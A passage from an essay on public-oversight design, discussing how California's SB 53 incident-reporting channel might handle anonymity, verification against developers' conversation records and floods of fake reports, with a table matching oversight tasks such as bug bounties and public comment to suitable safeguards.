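Channels for reporting AI incidents need a different design. California's SB 53 lets members of the public, as well as companies, report major safety incidents to the state, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Such a channel needs many potential reporters because serious failures may be rare and scattered. Suppose people hold ten million conversations with AI a day, one in a million goes badly wrong, and one in a hundred of the people affected reports it. The state would then receive its first report after about ten days on average. If half of those who would have reported did not, it would take about twenty days.

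The state can check a report by asking the developer for the record of the conversation and trying to reproduce the failure, so it does not have to count reports or trust the people who send them. A real-name rule would therefore add little, and it could deter an employee who fears dismissal or a user whose conversation was about something private. Anonymous reporting with a personhood credential would limit mass submissions at less risk to these people, though details in the report might still identify them.

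Staff could still miss real reports if they receive many invented ones, and Narayanan lists fake tips to whistleblower lines among the things that AI has made easy to produce. Staff could deal first with reports that include evidence they can check, such as a conversation's time and identification number. They should also investigate a random sample of the others, because someone who witnesses a serious failure may not have saved any proof.

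### Breadth or a few able people

The right remedy depends on what each kind of oversight needs from its participants.

| Task | What it needs | Remedy that fits | People it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Community Notes | Enough raters on opposing sides | One account per person, with privacy | One political side, if it distrusts the check more |
| Finding flaws in a draft regulation | A few people with the right knowledge, whom the agency cannot identify in advance | Open entry, with staff judging the argument | Experts and first-time commenters who expect staff only to skim |
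| Measuring opinion on a regulation or an AI model's behaviour | A representative cross-section | Random selection | People who distrust the organisers |
| Finding software bugs | A few skilled people, and staff to check their reports | Caps that rise with a person's record | Newcomers |
| Forecasting | A small group whose errors differ | Scores, with separate rankings for declared bots | People with unusual views |
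| Reporting AI incidents | Many people in many situations | Anonymous entry and checks against developers' records | Employees and users who fear exposure |

Public comment is hard to design because officials often use it for two of these tasks at once. They look for information they lack, and they treat the number of comments as a sign of public opinion, as some members of the South Coast board may have done. The second use makes it worthwhile to flood officials with comments.

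An agency could measure opinion with a random sample and announce that it will judge open comments only by the information they add. A campaign would then gain little from sending 20,000 letters, and commenters would have less reason to care how many other comments came from machines. However, many people who comment have no special information and want only to tell officials that they object. Those left out of the sample would have less reason to write, whatever they believed about bots.
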